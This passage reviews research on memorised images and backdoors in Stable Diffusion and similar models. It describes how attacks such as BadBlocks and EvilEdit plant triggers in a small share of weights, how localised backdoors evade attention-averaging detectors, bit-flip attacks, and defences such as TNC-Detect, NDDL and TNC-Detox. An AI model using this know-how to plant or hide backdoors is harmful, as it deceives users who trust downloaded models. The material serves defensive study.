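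Similar redundancy is common in image classifiers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on a random 20% of the neurons in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. On a standard set of small images, its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. If many different subsets of neurons carry nearly the same information, deleting a few neurons won't remove it. This makes it plausible that diffusion models also hold backups of memorised images, but recognising an object takes much less information than reproducing a photograph.

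### Whether different inputs use the same weights

If an image were stored in a few weights, every input that produces it should depend on them. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with 100 embeddings that all produce one memorised image. They ran the first denoising step for each embedding from the same noise and measured how much the activations in each layer differed between embeddings.

The activations for the 100 embeddings of one image differed about as much as those for the captions of 100 different memorised images. This is almost unavoidable in the value layers, because their output is a linear function of the text embedding and the embeddings were far apart. The feed-forward layers are a better test because they also process the image. The differences in those layers were slightly smaller for the 100 embeddings of one image than for the 100 captions, but still large.

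The researchers then ran NeMo and Wanda separately for each embedding. For each pair of embeddings, they divided the number of weights a method selected for both by the number it selected for at least one. With Wanda, this overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first value layer and above 0.8 in the others. But NeMo selected nothing in three of those others, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

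An overlap of 0.6 is weaker evidence against locality than it may seem, because two sets of equal size with that overlap share three quarters of their members, while two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005. The comparison between images is more informative. Selections for the same image overlapped about as much as selections for different images, so the selected weights don't identify which image the model is copying.

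This could also explain Chavhan and colleagues' result. Both studies can be right if the Wanda method selects many of the same general-purpose weights regardless of the image.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also cite the fact that NeMo and Wanda identify different weights as evidence against locality. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two methods search different matrices and could never have selected the same weights. It matters more that changing either set stops most of the copying that the original captions trigger, just as researchers could suppress Van Gogh's style through either kind of layer.

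### Pruning more weights

The memorised images might still sit in a few neurons if the methods had removed too little. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore increased the share of weights that Wanda pruned and repeated the 50-step search.

| Share of searched weights pruned | Verbatim images reproduced | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
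| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

The unpruned model's FID was 14.44. At 10% pruning, the search almost always failed, but the model also became much worse at generating other images. When the researchers paraphrased the memorised captions, the pruned model's images matched the new captions less well (a CLIP score of 0.33, down from 0.37) and differed greatly from the unpruned model's images (an FID of 80.70 between the two sets).

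Ten per cent of the matrices searched is about 5 million weights, or 0.6% of the U-Net, so a small share of the network can be necessary for copying these images. But the same weights are also necessary for much else, so the experiment gives no evidence of a separate store that could be deleted. It also can't show where the images are stored, because damage that worsens everything the model generates will worsen its copies too.

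The researchers repeated NeMo for five rounds, each time searching for new embeddings that reproduced the images and silencing the neurons that NeMo found for them. After the fifth round, the search still reproduced 99% of the images. In some cases NeMo found no more neurons to silence, even though the image still appeared.

### Removing images by fine-tuning

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they trained the whole denoiser. They first used a pruned model to generate substitutes for each memorised image, with similar content but different details. In each epoch, they searched for embeddings that brought back the originals, then trained the model to produce the substitutes from those embeddings. They also trained it on ordinary images to preserve its other abilities.

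After five epochs, a 50-step search reproduced only 2% of the verbatim images, and FID had improved from 14.44 to 13.61. Other fine-tuning methods left far more images reproducible. The figure was 39% for SISS, which is meant to make a model forget particular training images. For two concept-erasure methods, ESD and Concept Ablation, it was 98% and 97%, although prompting with the original captions alone reproduced only 11% and 29%.

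Even full fine-tuning didn't remove the images completely by this standard, as a 100-step search from a random start still reproduced 29% of them. A 100-step search also reproduced 8% of never-memorised images, but it started from their captions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. When the researchers also used 100-step searches during training, the same test reproduced only 5% of the images, and the FID was 14.36.

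LoRA failed to remove the memorised images, which Kowalczuk and colleagues take as further evidence that removal requires changes throughout the model. But LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, not the number of weights that can change, so its failure does not show whether removal needs many weights.

Similarly, the success of full fine-tuning doesn't show that every weight had to change. A better test would apply the same training to only the value layers, or only the weights Wanda selected, and check whether the search still fails.

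### How far the result extends

The main result also holds for Stable Diffusion v2.0, where Kowalczuk and colleagues identified 32 clearly memorised images. After pruning with NeMo, which required stronger settings, the original captions reproduced 6% of the images and the search reproduced all of them. After pruning with Wanda, the captions reproduced none and the search reproduced 53%. Full fine-tuning reduced the share the search reproduced to 6%, though this time FID worsened slightly, from 15.21 to 16.01.

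The evidence is weaker for templates. To detect partial copies, the researchers compared the foreground of each image separately. By this measure, the search reproduced 35% of the template images after NeMo and 24% after Wanda pruning, compared with 7% of never-memorised images.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised captions, and newer models have had more duplicates removed from their training data. Both models in the study are U-Nets, so the experiments don't test diffusion transformers. The researchers didn't prune self-attention or convolution layers, and they acknowledge that these layers could show signs of locality.

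The failure of pruning on single images also does not automatically extend to broad concepts. A model can lose one photograph of a car and still draw cars, while erasing "car" has to affect countless possible pictures. The failure is a reason for caution about concept erasure, which needs to be tested separately.

Whether suppressing a single image is enough, without removing it, depends partly on who has access to the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues also searched for actual words that brought back the images after pruning, and found none. Pruning may therefore be adequate for an online service that accepts only typed prompts. Anyone who downloads the weights can supply an embedding directly, so pruning would not satisfy a request to delete a photograph from a published model.

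## Planting a backdoor in a small share of the weights, and detecting it

People who download a published model have to trust whoever uploaded it. An attacker can take an open model such as Stable Diffusion, alter its weights so that a secret trigger in the prompt produces an output the attacker chose, and upload it as an ordinary model. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The model works normally without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal the backdoor. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoor can spread further when a company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it as a service without knowing the backdoor is there.

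Backdoors also show how few weights it takes to add a behaviour. The original model has no link between the trigger and the target, so the attack has to create one, and it fails in practice if other images visibly change.

### Training one block of the U-Net

Early attacks trained the whole U-Net, the whole text encoder or both. Wu and colleagues developed BadBlocks to find out how much of this training is necessary, and compared its training requirements with those of three earlier attacks. The training times are for one pass through the data on the same kind of processor.

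| Attack | Part trained | Weights trained | Share of the package | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | U-Net and text encoder | 1,066 million | 100% | 9.5 hours |
| BadT2I | U-Net | 859 million | 81% | 7.5 hours |
| RickRolling | Text encoder | 123 million | 12% | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | Part of the U-Net's second half | 18 million | 1.7% | 1.4 hours |

BadBlocks tests its attack on two versions of Stable Diffusion and on Realistic Vision, a fine-tuned version published by other developers. Attack success is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's target.

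| Model | Attack success | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 |
| Realistic Vision v4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 |

The backdoor itself probably did not improve FID in the last two models. Wu and colleagues trained them on captioned photographs from the COCO collection. If they also used COCO photographs to compute FID, the training would have moved ordinary images closer to the reference set and could have hidden some of the backdoor's damage. Training the same block on the same photographs without a backdoor would separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the photographs. The comparison with full training is more informative. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, FID rose by about 4% with BadBlocks and by 73% when the attack trained the whole U-Net.

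Training more blocks did not help, and training too many could weaken the backdoor. Wu and colleagues conclude that some components are particularly sensitive, but they contradict themselves about which ones. In the text, they write that normalisation layers and transformer blocks are enough together, with some loss of image quality, and that the convolutional layers only help to preserve quality. In a figure caption, they write that an attack needs at least the convolutional layers and the transformer blocks. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the whole block, but not about particular weights inside it. All of these results come from the attack's developers.

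Unlike with a memorised image, the weights that changed to plant a backdoor are known. BadBlocks changes 18 million weights and leaves the rest exactly as they were, so restoring the original values of those 18 million would remove the backdoor completely. The backdoor is in those weights because the attacker chose to train them. RickRolling produces a backdoor in the text encoder without changing the U-Net at all, so there is no one part of the network where backdoors naturally occur.

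The changed weights also can't produce the target alone, because the rest of the U-Net has to pass on the trigger and carry out the denoising. BadBlocks makes the model reproduce a particular picture, and 18 million weights are more than enough to hold the 16,384 numbers of a compressed image. But Wu and colleagues found that a single block had difficulty reproducing detailed targets when few of the training examples contained the backdoor.

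### Redirecting a phrase

EvilEdit (Wang et al., 2024) plants a backdoor without training or data. It rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention with a closed-form edit so that, for example, a phrase about a dog makes the model draw a zebra. Those matrices hold 2.2% of the U-Net's weights, about as many as BadBlocks trains.

The two attacks are similar in size but differ greatly in what they add to the model. Stable Diffusion can already draw zebras, so EvilEdit, like other closed-form edits, only has to redirect the phrase. Its success is therefore not evidence that the edited weights store the target.

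Wang and colleagues also ran EvilEdit themselves. Its trigger produced the target in only 46.8% of cases, compared with 100% for two versions of BadT2I. However, EvilEdit changed ordinary images less than the three other attacks in the comparison. The FID between its ordinary images and a clean model's was 36.28, while the other attacks' scores ranged from 39.27 to 54.80.

Later attacks have extended this approach. REDEditing (2025) also uses model editing. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) edits key and value matrices too, but ties the backdoor to a prompt's meaning, so differently worded prompts can activate it.

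Newer models often have several text encoders, but this may not protect them from backdoors. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, 2026) reports successful backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 after tuning fewer than 0.2% of the parameters in its three encoders. The encoders have roughly 5.5 billion weights between them, so 0.2% is still about 11 million. Another attack, MasqLoRA, puts the backdoor in a separate low-rank file that users add to a model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

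Attackers, like people who edit concepts for legitimate reasons, have trouble changing one concept without affecting others. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained models to produce unsafe images from harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The effect spread to untargeted prompts, partly because their concepts were similar to the targeted ones, and this made the tampering easier to notice.

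### Concentration in weights and denoising steps

BadBlocks trains only a part of the network that its developers chose. In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined where backdoor training has its effect. They found that gradients accumulate abnormally in certain weights, and that only a limited number of denoising steps matter much for planting the backdoor. STEBA, an attack that exploits both findings, was up to 15.07 times as fast as ordinary backdoor training and used 82% less memory. Yu Pan worked on both BadBlocks and *STEDiff*, so the two papers are not fully independent.

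These savings show that much of the usual training is unnecessary, but they don't show that the backdoor has to be in the weights with the largest gradients. A gradient only indicates which changes would reduce the training loss fastest. If the attacker froze the weights with the largest gradients, training others might work as well, just as fine-tuning randomly chosen weights often works.

The same concentration also helps defenders. Pan and colleagues' detector, STEDF, looks for the abnormal pattern in the weights and for differences between denoising steps. They report a detection rate of up to 99.8%. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests STEDF on five attacks and reports accuracies between 89.3% and 99.3%. The lowest was for STEBA, the attack Pan and colleagues introduced in the same paper as STEDF.

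It's less clear which denoising steps matter most. Wang and colleagues found the signs of BadT2I mainly in the first 20% of the process, and the signs of EvilEdit within the first 60%. Li and colleagues divided the 50 steps into three stages and found BadT2I easiest to detect in the middle stage and hardest in the early one. The two groups measured different quantities. A backdoor may start to act early but affect some measurements only later, so the steps where it is easiest to detect may not be the ones where it has to act.

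### Why averaging can hide a local change

Detectors that examine attention use attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image draws on a given word in the prompt. With many backdoors, a trigger in the prompt tends to make the other words' maps look alike. T2IShield, a detector from 2024, averages the maps over denoising steps and U-Net blocks, measures how much the averaged maps differ between words, and flags the prompt if the difference is below a threshold.

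Suppose the maps in a normal layer have a difference score of 1.0, those in an affected layer have a score of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. If a backdoor affects all 16 cross-attention layers, the average score is 0.2 and the detector flags the prompt. If it affects only three layers, the average is

(13 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2) / 16 = 0.85

and the prompt passes. (T2IShield averages the maps before scoring them, so this only illustrates the dilution.) Wu and colleagues report that backdoors confined to a small part of the network mostly escaped this kind of detector.

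Checking each layer separately would avoid the dilution but cause more false alarms. If 16 independent tests each flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, together they would flag about 15%.

The queries in every layer depend on the unfinished image, so once the altered block has changed that image, attention in the untouched layers can change at later steps. Wu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that most attention maps stay normal because most weights are unchanged. A detector that follows the whole denoising process may find traces outside the altered block.

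### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

Subtracting the weights of a trusted copy from those of a suspicious model reveals any change, however small. Wu and colleagues report that BadBlocks leaves a much smaller average difference than attacks on the whole U-Net, and suggest this makes it harder to detect. But the average is low mainly because most of the differences are zero. Checking each layer separately would show that only one block had changed.

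This comparison needs a trusted copy of exactly the same version, and it can't distinguish a backdoor from legitimate changes. Realistic Vision's weights differ from Stable Diffusion's because its developers trained it to produce more photographic images, and saving a model at lower precision changes many weights slightly. A comparison is enough to check a file that is supposed to be an unmodified copy of a well-known model, but for the thousands of fine-tuned versions that people share, it can only show which weights to examine.

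If the backdoor is in a LoRA file, as with MasqLoRA, the base model will still match the trusted copy, so the user has to check the LoRA file as well.

### Following the denoising process

Several detectors instead look for unusual behaviour while the model generates an image. Wang and colleagues designed theirs, TNC-Detect, for an outside auditor who can't see the weights. The company that runs the model provides a log of its noise predictions, and the detector measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

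TNC_t = MSE( ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1} )

Here ε̂_t is the predicted noise at step t, and MSE is the average squared difference. The auditor first runs 500 clean prompts to find the normal mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step. A new prompt counts as suspicious if, at any step in the range checked, TNC_t exceeds

τ_t = μ_t + k_t σ_t

The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 to 6. It is low where the normal values vary widely, to keep the detector sensitive, and high where they are stable, to limit false alarms.

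Detection accuracy averaged 86.1% over five attacks. It was 96.2% for VillanDiffusion, which makes the target dominate the whole image, but only 74.4% for EvilEdit. Wang and colleagues suggest that EvilEdit is harder to detect because its target usually fills only part of the image.

Li and colleagues' detector, NDDL, needs more access but combines more evidence. At every step, it summarises the cross-attention, the unfinished image and the predicted noise in a short list of numbers. A small separate network, trained only on ordinary prompts, predicts the next list from the current one. NDDL averages the prediction error over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the highest average exceeds a threshold. On BadT2I, its accuracy was 63.5% using attention alone, 59.5% using the unfinished image alone, 58.7% using the noise alone and 99.0% using all three.

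Li and colleagues also prove a limit on what such a detector can guarantee. Suppose the small network's error on normal behaviour is at most η at some step, and the backdoor shifts r by δ. Then

error on an ordinary prompt ≤ η

error on a triggered prompt ≥ ‖δ‖ − η

The two are guaranteed to be separate only if ‖δ‖ is greater than 2η, though the detector may still catch a smaller shift.

The table compares the accuracy that the two groups report. Each group used its own set of five attacks, but both sets included EvilEdit. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of T2IShield.

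| Detector | What the defender needs | EvilEdit, Li and colleagues | EvilEdit, Wang and colleagues | Average, Li and colleagues | Average, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | Several images per prompt | 62.5% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| T2IShield | Attention maps | 85.3% | 51.0%, 49.1% | 82.0% | 53.8%, 56.5% |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | 94.8% | 63.4% | 90.0% | 75.1% |
| STEDF | Weights and denoising steps | 98.0% | | 96.1% | |
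| NDDL | Attention, unfinished images, noise, ordinary prompts | 98.5% | | 98.1% | |
| TNC-Detect | Noise log, 500 clean prompts | | 74.4% | | 86.1% |

Guessing would give 50% on a test with equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts, such as Li and colleagues'. So T2IShield did no better than chance on EvilEdit in one study but detected it fairly well in the other. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold and is also 50% at chance, shows the same gap (85.8% against 53.6% and 50.1%), so the choice of threshold can't explain the difference.

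The attack may explain part of the difference. If Wang and colleagues used the same EvilEdit model for detection as for their repair tests, more than half of its triggered prompts produced no zebra. Even a detector that flagged every successful trigger and nothing else would then score only about 73%. But this can't explain the BadT2I results, because that attack succeeded every time and T2IShield still detected it only at chance level. The studies also used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different prompts. Each group found its own detector best on average, so it would be useful for a third group to compare them on the same backdoored models.

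*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) describes NaviT2I, a detector that looks for words that change neuron activations unusually strongly. Wang and colleagues point out that it relies mainly on the first denoising step, and found that it barely worked on a backdoor whose effects appear later (52.7%). *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) instead uses the model's response to scaled cross-attention. This method also needs access to the weights and internal activations, plus a small set of ordinary prompts.

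Detection methods have been tested less on diffusion transformers. For the RickRolling attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.2% for NDDL and 83.8% for NaviT2I. They report 42.2% for UFID, which is worse than guessing.

A detector with high accuracy on a balanced test can still be too inaccurate for everyday use, because real triggers are rare. If a detector with 98.5% accuracy is wrong equally often on ordinary and triggered prompts, it mistakenly flags 1.5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, it would raise about 150 false alarms for every trigger it caught. Running the detector once on a selected set of prompts before deployment would be more practical than using it to block live prompts, but the set would have to include the trigger.

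### Changing the prompt

Small changes to the prompt can reveal a backdoor or stop it from activating. UFID makes random changes to the prompt, generates several images and checks whether they remain unusually similar. It works on services that return only images, but it needs about four images per prompt, and its average accuracy was below 65% in both studies. *BlackMirror* (2026) also needs no internal access. It looks for differences between the prompt and the content of the image.

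NDDL can also identify the trigger words. It replaces each word in turn with one that has little meaning and checks how much the suspicion score falls. Li and colleagues report how often this found every part of the trigger.

| Kind of trigger | NDDL | NaviT2I | T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 98.8% | 96.8% | 86.8% |
| Several tokens | 98.5% | 96.8% | 81.3% |
| Special character | 96.0% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
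| Whole sentence | 89.2% | 81.5% | 73.8% |

A service could then delete those words and generate the image normally. However, a backdoor tied to the meaning of a prompt may still work when the wording changes. Deleting the words also leaves the backdoor in the weights.

### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to replace the altered weights with those of a trusted copy, but a company that has fine-tuned the model may lose its changes. Wang and colleagues therefore developed TNC-Detox, which repairs the model by training it further. It needs one prompt that the detector has flagged and a reference model that responds normally to that prompt. A language model writes 100 variations of the prompt, and both image models generate pictures for them. Training then moves the backdoored model's noise predictions towards those that lead to the reference pictures and away from those that lead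 to the attacker's target.

The repair was tested on four attacks in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and compared with UCE and REFACT, two methods that edit the trigger's meaning. The table shows averages. FID here measures the distance between the repaired model's ordinary images and those of a clean model.

| Model | Attack success | FID, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 84.9% | 42.89 |
| REFACT | 48.5% | 43.02 |
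| UCE | 23.2% | 90.21 |
| TNC-Detox | 1.5% | 42.40 |

TNC-Detox worsened FID on ordinary images for three of the four attacks. For EvilEdit, it rose from 36.28 to 44.36. The average FID improved only because FID fell from 54.80 to 35.11 for the fourth attack.

The reference model in this test was the clean version of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model the researchers had backdoored. This makes the test easier than most real cases, where nobody has a clean version of the company's fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues also repaired SDXL with v1.4 as the reference, so the reference doesn't have to share an architecture with the model being repaired.

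UCE suppressed EvilEdit's backdoor but didn't restore the trigger phrase's original meaning, which EvilEdit had overwritten. UCE made the phrase behave like an empty prompt, which lowered attack success from 46.8% to 0.6%, but the model still didn't generate the dog that the phrase had originally described. UCE also raised the FID of ordinary images from 36.28 to 112.40.

TNC-Detox trains only on the denoising steps where the detector found a problem. For one version of BadT2I, 50 rounds of this training reduced attack success to zero, while 50 rounds spread over all the steps left it at 41.8%. Training on all the steps for 200 rounds reduced it to 0.3%, but with an FID of 50.62 for ordinary images, compared with 46.62 for the targeted training. Targeting the affected steps therefore makes the repair faster and less damaging, but it isn't necessary.

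These success rates are for prompts that contain the original trigger. Pruning also stopped most memorised images from appearing for their original captions, but Kowalczuk and colleagues found other inputs that still reproduced them. A similar search on the repaired models would test whether the training had removed the backdoor or only stopped the known trigger from activating it.

### Flipping single bits

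An even smaller change would be to flip one bit of one weight. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, some of which affect its value far more than others. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, so a single flipped bit can change the network enormously. Attackers can sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory while a model is running, without altering the published file.

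Li, Meng and colleagues report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping one bit can plant a backdoor in an image classifier with full-precision weights. Other studies aim only to damage the model. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues reduced six convolutional networks and four language models to chance accuracy. Under ideal conditions, the attack succeeded in at least 81.5% of runs for every model, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that the damage from flipping one bit varies with the model and with how the bit is chosen.

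Nobody appears to have published a targeted bit-flip attack on the weights of a diffusion model that generates images. Existing studies of faults in diffusion models cover random hardware errors. In *Dependability Evaluation of Stable Diffusion with Soft Errors on the Model Parameters*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) injected errors into some of Stable Diffusion's critical layers. *DRIFT* (2026) examined how the effect of an error in diffusion transformers depends on the bit, denoising step and block in which it occurs. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) tested random errors in the weights and activations of video models.

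Even if a diffusion model tolerated random errors well, flipping one chosen bit could still do great harm. Abumandour and colleagues studied convolutional networks that stored most weights in eight bits, which limits how far one flip can move a weight. These weights held between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits, so a random flip usually did little. But flipping a bit in a typical bias (a number added to a neuron's output), which the networks stored in 32 bits, changed the output 65 to 12,000 times as much, measured by expected squared change.

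A backdoor may also have to change more weights in an image generator than in a classifier. In a classifier, it only has to raise the score of the attacker's chosen class, while in an image generator it has to produce a recognisable target over many denoising steps. Silencing one neuron was enough to stop Stable Diffusion from copying some memorised images, but suppressing an output is easier than adding one that appears only with a trigger.
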